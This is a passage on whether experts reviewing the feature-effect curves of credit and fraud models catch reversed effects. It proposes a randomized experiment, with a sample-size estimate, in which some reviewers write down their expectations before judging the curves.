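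None of these experiments showed experts a believable curve that ran in the wrong direction. The fraud analysts recognised irrelevant features, but a relevant feature with its effect reversed may be harder to spot. Five of the seven data scientists who examined a loan model found a reason why the chance of repayment should rise with debt. Nobody had planted that pattern, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have accepted a false one.

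One experiment could cover both questions. Researchers could reverse some curves in a model, as Liu and Yang did with risk factors in the stroke models, and ask half of the reviewers, chosen at random, to write down their expectations first. They would count how many reversed curves each half caught and how many correct curves it rejected. If each reviewer judged one reversed curve, and writing expectations down raised the share caught from 60% to 80%, about 80 reviewers in each half would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Few banks have that many reviewers, so several would probably have to run the experiment together.
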